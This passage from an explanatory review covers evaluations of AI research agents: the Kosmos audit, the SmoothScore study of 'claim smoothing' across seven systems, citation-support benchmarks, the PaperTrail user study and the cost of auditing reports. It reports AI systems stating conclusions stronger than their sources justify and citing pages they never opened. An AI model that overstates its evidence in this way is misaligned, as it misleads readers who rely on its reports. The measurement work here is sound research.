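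But a "refuted" synthesis may still be true. One report compared mice whose brains had cooled with mice kept warm. Polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of a class of membrane lipids in the cooled group and 30.0% in the warm group, and Kosmos interpreted the shift as an adaptation to cold. The expert rejected this because the difference was small and the untreated mice fell between the two groups, but added that more evidence might support it. Like D1, the interpretation was a plausible guess that went beyond its premises.

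The audit didn't test the links, because the experts could not see the cited code or papers. One refuted statement reported a very strong correlation that the expert could not reproduce, apparently because Kosmos had mixed up the values for some of the mice. The linked notebook probably contains the same mix-up, so a reader who checked the statement against the notebook would probably have found that they agreed.

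Kosmos's developers chose the reports, wrote the rules and clarified statements that the experts found unclear. The audit is reasonable evidence that inference was the weak part of Kosmos, but its 19 synthesis statements are too few to show how weak, and it covers no other system. Mitchener and colleagues also report that evaluators found Kosmos prone to excessively strong claims. One of the discoveries they showcase is overstated in this way. Kosmos concluded that cooled brains recycle nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, instead of making new ones. The data contained only the amounts present at one time, which can't show how fast either process runs, and the researchers accept that the conclusion about new production isn't definitive.

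### Conclusions stronger than their sources

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, looked for the same fault in seven systems built by others. They call a conclusion *smoothed* if some of the evidence supports it but it is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole justifies.

The SmoothScore program first extracts a report's main conclusions. For each one, a "support agent" searches all the documents the report cites for evidence in favour, and a "skeptic agent" searches them for exceptions, limits and counterevidence. The program groups the findings by topic, and a language model then scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. A score of 3 or more means the conclusion is materially misleading, and 4 or more means severe smoothing.

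SmoothScore would check D2 (the operator must inspect this pump every year) against all three sources together instead of one citation at a time. It would probably also catch the error in "T-40 pumps need yearly inspection", because the skeptic agent would find that the bulletin applies only to pumps built before 2017. It would miss a valve fitted later unless one of the cited documents mentioned it.

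The largest of the four sets of questions, ResearcherBench, produced more than 400 conclusions per system:

| System | No smoothing | Score of 3 or more | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 37% | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19% | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST | 18% | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 14% | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu | 12% | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 2% | 93% | 35% |

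The order was similar on the other three sets. GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 already had successors when the study appeared, but Claude Opus 5.5 had been out for only weeks, so the fault is not confined to outdated models.

Some conclusions extended a result beyond the conditions of the original test, as B* does with the bulletin. Others described a partial solution as a complete one, such as the claim that a method "fundamentally resolves" a problem it only reduces. A third group combined separate findings into an untested claim. For example, one report listed three techniques that can each make a language model cheaper to run, then concluded that using all three would let a very large model run without a corresponding increase in delay, although none of the sources had tried them together. The memory records about violin lessons had the same fault.

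The wording of the question also seemed to matter. When asked which of two approaches is more promising, a system often picks one and omits qualifications that would weaken the case for it. The wording is partly the cause, and a user could instead ask under what conditions each approach works better.

### How far the judges agree with people

Two people scored 73 of the conclusions using the same rules as the model. They gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 96% of the time. The model matched the first person's score 56% of the time and was within one point 93% of the time, so it agreed with the first person about as often as the second person did.

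This is only limited reassurance, because people don't agree very closely on how much a conclusion overstates its evidence. The first person gave a score of 3 or more to 62% of the conclusions that the model had scored that high. If that share held for Claude Sonnet 5, a person would confirm smoothing in about 37% of its conclusions, rather than the model's 60%, plus any cases the model had missed. The differences between systems are probably more reliable than the rates, since the same model judged every system.

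SmoothScore scores only conclusions, so it can't show whether inferred claims are worse than copied ones. Among the evaluations covered here, only the Kosmos audit scores both kinds of claim in the same reports. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) finds no benchmark that checks every step from a claim to its citation, to the cited passage, and to the reliability of the source.

*DeepFact* (2026) deals with unreliable human labels by allowing them to be revised. Its verifier reads the whole report for context, searches for relevant documents, and queries each document for details that a summary might omit. When its verdict differs from the benchmark's label, it can propose a new label with reasons, and expert auditors review the labels over several rounds. This seems sensible for long reports, where the original labeler may have overlooked a source. Because the labels change, a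 verifier's score depends on which version it was tested against.

### Reading the pages before citing them

For two of the seven systems, the smoothing study also counted how many of the cited pages the agent had opened. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of them, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the other cited pages, the agents worked from short extracts in the search results. Luna's extracts had a median length of 585 characters. An extract of the bulletin could easily include "no shut-off valve" and omit the date.

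Singha Roy and colleagues therefore had both models write their reports again, this time with the full text of the documents they had cited, with instructions to match the strength of each claim to the evidence, or with both. The table shows the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more:

| What the model received | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
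| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Doing both removed more than half of the smoothing. The new reports were 30% to 40% longer but contained slightly fewer conclusions. In the paper's example, the model kept its main point and dropped the overstatement. Peters and Chin-Yee found that telling models to avoid inaccuracies made their summaries broader, so the exact instruction probably matters. Giving the model the documents also helps, because it can't restore a qualification that isn't in its input.

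The evidence SmoothScore collects could also help a model revise a finished report. When the models revised their drafts with this evidence, Luna's score on expert-written marking criteria rose by 4.4 points and Sonnet's by 12.0. With the full documents, which were about five to ten times as long, the scores rose by 4.1 and 9.7 points. These criteria measure a report's overall quality, so the gains don't show directly that the reports' conclusions became more cautious.

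### Why citation scores differ so much

Other evaluations test whether the linked page supports the sentence that cites it, and their results vary widely. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), citation accuracy on DeepResearch Bench ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, a set of 100 tasks drawn from real use of the search service Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. The DeepResearch Bench figures are from 2025 and describe systems that their developers have since replaced.

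Onweller and colleagues also took some of their questions from DeepResearch Bench, but found support rates of only 39% to 77% for the strongest models. Newer models are unlikely to have become that much worse at citing, so the stricter rule for assigning citations to sentences probably explains part of the gap. Readers therefore need to know which rule was used to interpret a support rate.

When Onweller and colleagues raised the agent's limit from 2 to 150 searches and other tool calls, GPT-5.4's support rate fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. Nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, which is plausible, but their method would produce some decline even if the agent reasoned perfectly. An agent that has read more sources can write more sentences that combine several of them,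 and the one-page check counts those sentences as unsupported.

The smoothing study gives some reason to doubt the overload explanation. Systems that cited more documents tended to smooth more, but among reports from the same system, the number of documents made almost no difference. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, since Onweller and colleagues set the search limit themselves and measured something else. To settle the question, someone would have to repeat their experiment with a judge that reads all the relevant sources together.

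*DeepResearchEval* (2026) relies even less on citations, because a cited page can support a false claim and some claims in reports have no citation. Its agent picks out statements about checkable details such as numbers, dates and people, gathers its own evidence, and labels each statement right, wrong or unknown. The "unknown" label is useful for claims like D1, which nobody can confirm or refute from documents alone.

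### Whether readers use the trail

Links and derivation records help only if someone uses them. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that makes checking easier and tested it with researchers at NASA.

PaperTrail splits the papers and the model's answer into individual claims. It selects the paper claims relevant to the user's question, and a language model pairs each claim in the answer with a paper claim with the same meaning. The user can click a claim in the answer to see the matching paper claim and the passage it came from. The interface also lists relevant paper claims that the answer left out, which an ordinary citation can't show.

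In tests of claim extraction on two existing datasets, the program found 62% and 88% of the reference claims. Between 63% and 69% of the claims it extracted matched a reference claim, and many of the rest were valid but missing from the reference lists. These figures don't measure how well it pairs claims. Pairing works better for claims copied from a source than for inferred ones. No source states D2, so it would have no match, and PaperTrail would display this sound inference the same way as an invented claim.

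Each of the 26 researchers edited two drafts of about 300 words that a model had written about four papers on Mars exploration. They used PaperTrail for one and, for the other, an ordinary interface that showed the source passage behind a sentence. The results were:

| Measure | Ordinary interface | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance on the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
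| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

The falls in trust and usability were statistically significant, but the other two differences were not. Reliance was 1 if the researcher left the draft unchanged and fell with each word added, removed or replaced. The researchers trusted the model less but didn't edit its text significantly more than before.

The conditions made careful checking difficult. The instructions suggested 20 minutes per task, the model took about 90 seconds to answer each new question, and the participants didn't know the papers. More than half mentioned the lack of time, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint." But many people who use AI reports are also short of time and new to the subject, so the conditions may have been fairly realistic.

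The reliance score is based on how many words participants changed, regardless of whether the changes were right. Someone who checked every claim, found no errors and left the draft unchanged would score 1, as would someone who never checked. A better test would plant known errors in the drafts and count how many each group removed. With 26 participants, the study could also have missed a modest effect. It does show that making people more sceptical doesn't reliably make them correct more, so a developer shouldn't assume that people have checked a report just because its trail is visible.

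### What a full audit costs

The researchers' reluctance is understandable, because checking a long report takes a lot of time. A Kosmos report with 100 claims in the same proportions as the audit would have 54 from data analysis, 27 from the literature and 19 syntheses. Mitchener and colleagues assume that an expert needs two hours for an analysis and 15 minutes to read a paper. An auditor who repeated the work for every claim and spent 15 minutes on each synthesis would need about 120 hours, or three working weeks, which would cost $12,000 at $100 an hour.

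This estimate is too high if several claims share a notebook, or if the auditor reads the code instead of rewriting it. For a report based only on documents, checking 100 claims at 15 minutes each would take 25 hours and cost $2,500. Tracing an inference through several sources would take longer than 15 minutes, while finding a quotation should take only a minute or two.

Data analysis takes 108 of the 120 hours in the Kosmos example. By the audit's error rates, the report would contain about 21 faulty claims: eight from data analysis, five from the literature and eight syntheses. An auditor who checked only the syntheses would therefore find eight of the 21 faulty claims (38%) in under five hours (4% of the total time). But like the experts in the audit, this auditor would be assuming that the underlying findings were correct.

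Checking a random sample of claims is a good way to estimate a report's accuracy, but it leaves errors outside the sample uncorrected. If an auditor checks 20 of a report's 100 claims and finds 16 correct, the report's accuracy is probably between about 64% and 96%. The auditor can correct the four errors found, but would expect roughly 16 more in the other 80 claims. Even a sample with no errors is only moderately reassuring, because if 12 of the 100 claims were wrong, a sample of 20 would miss all of them about 6% of the time.

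An auditor with a derivation graph can instead start with the claims that most others rest on. Suppose that ten of the 100 claims each serve as a premise for six others, and the remaining 30 stand alone. Each claim has a 10% chance of an error of its own, and a claim also fails if its premise does. If the auditor corrects every error in the claims checked, at 15 minutes per claim, the expected results are:

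| Claims checked | Hours | Faulty claims left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15.4 |
| 10 at random | 2.5 | 13.9 |
| 20 at random | 5 | 12.4 |
| The 10 that others rest on | 2.5 | 9.0 |
| All 100 | 25 | 0 |

Checking the ten key claims removes about four times as many faults as checking ten at random. The advantage depends on the shape of the graph, and it disappears if no claim depends on another. The last row is also optimistic, because human checkers disagree and make mistakes.

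Under this strategy, an auditor who only counts dependants would check a report's final conclusion last, because nothing else in the graph rests on it. Yet the conclusion is often the claim that the reader acts on and the one most likely to go beyond the evidence, so the auditor should count the reader's decision as a dependant too. Counting dependants also misses unrecorded premises, such as V (nobody fitted a valve later).

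With a few hours to check a report, most readers will probably do best to start from the conclusion they intend to act on, trace it back to its sources, and ask at each step what else would have to be true. In the pump example, they would start from D2, read three short documents and go to look at the pump. They can use any remaining time to check a random sample of the other claims, which gives some idea of how far to trust the rest.
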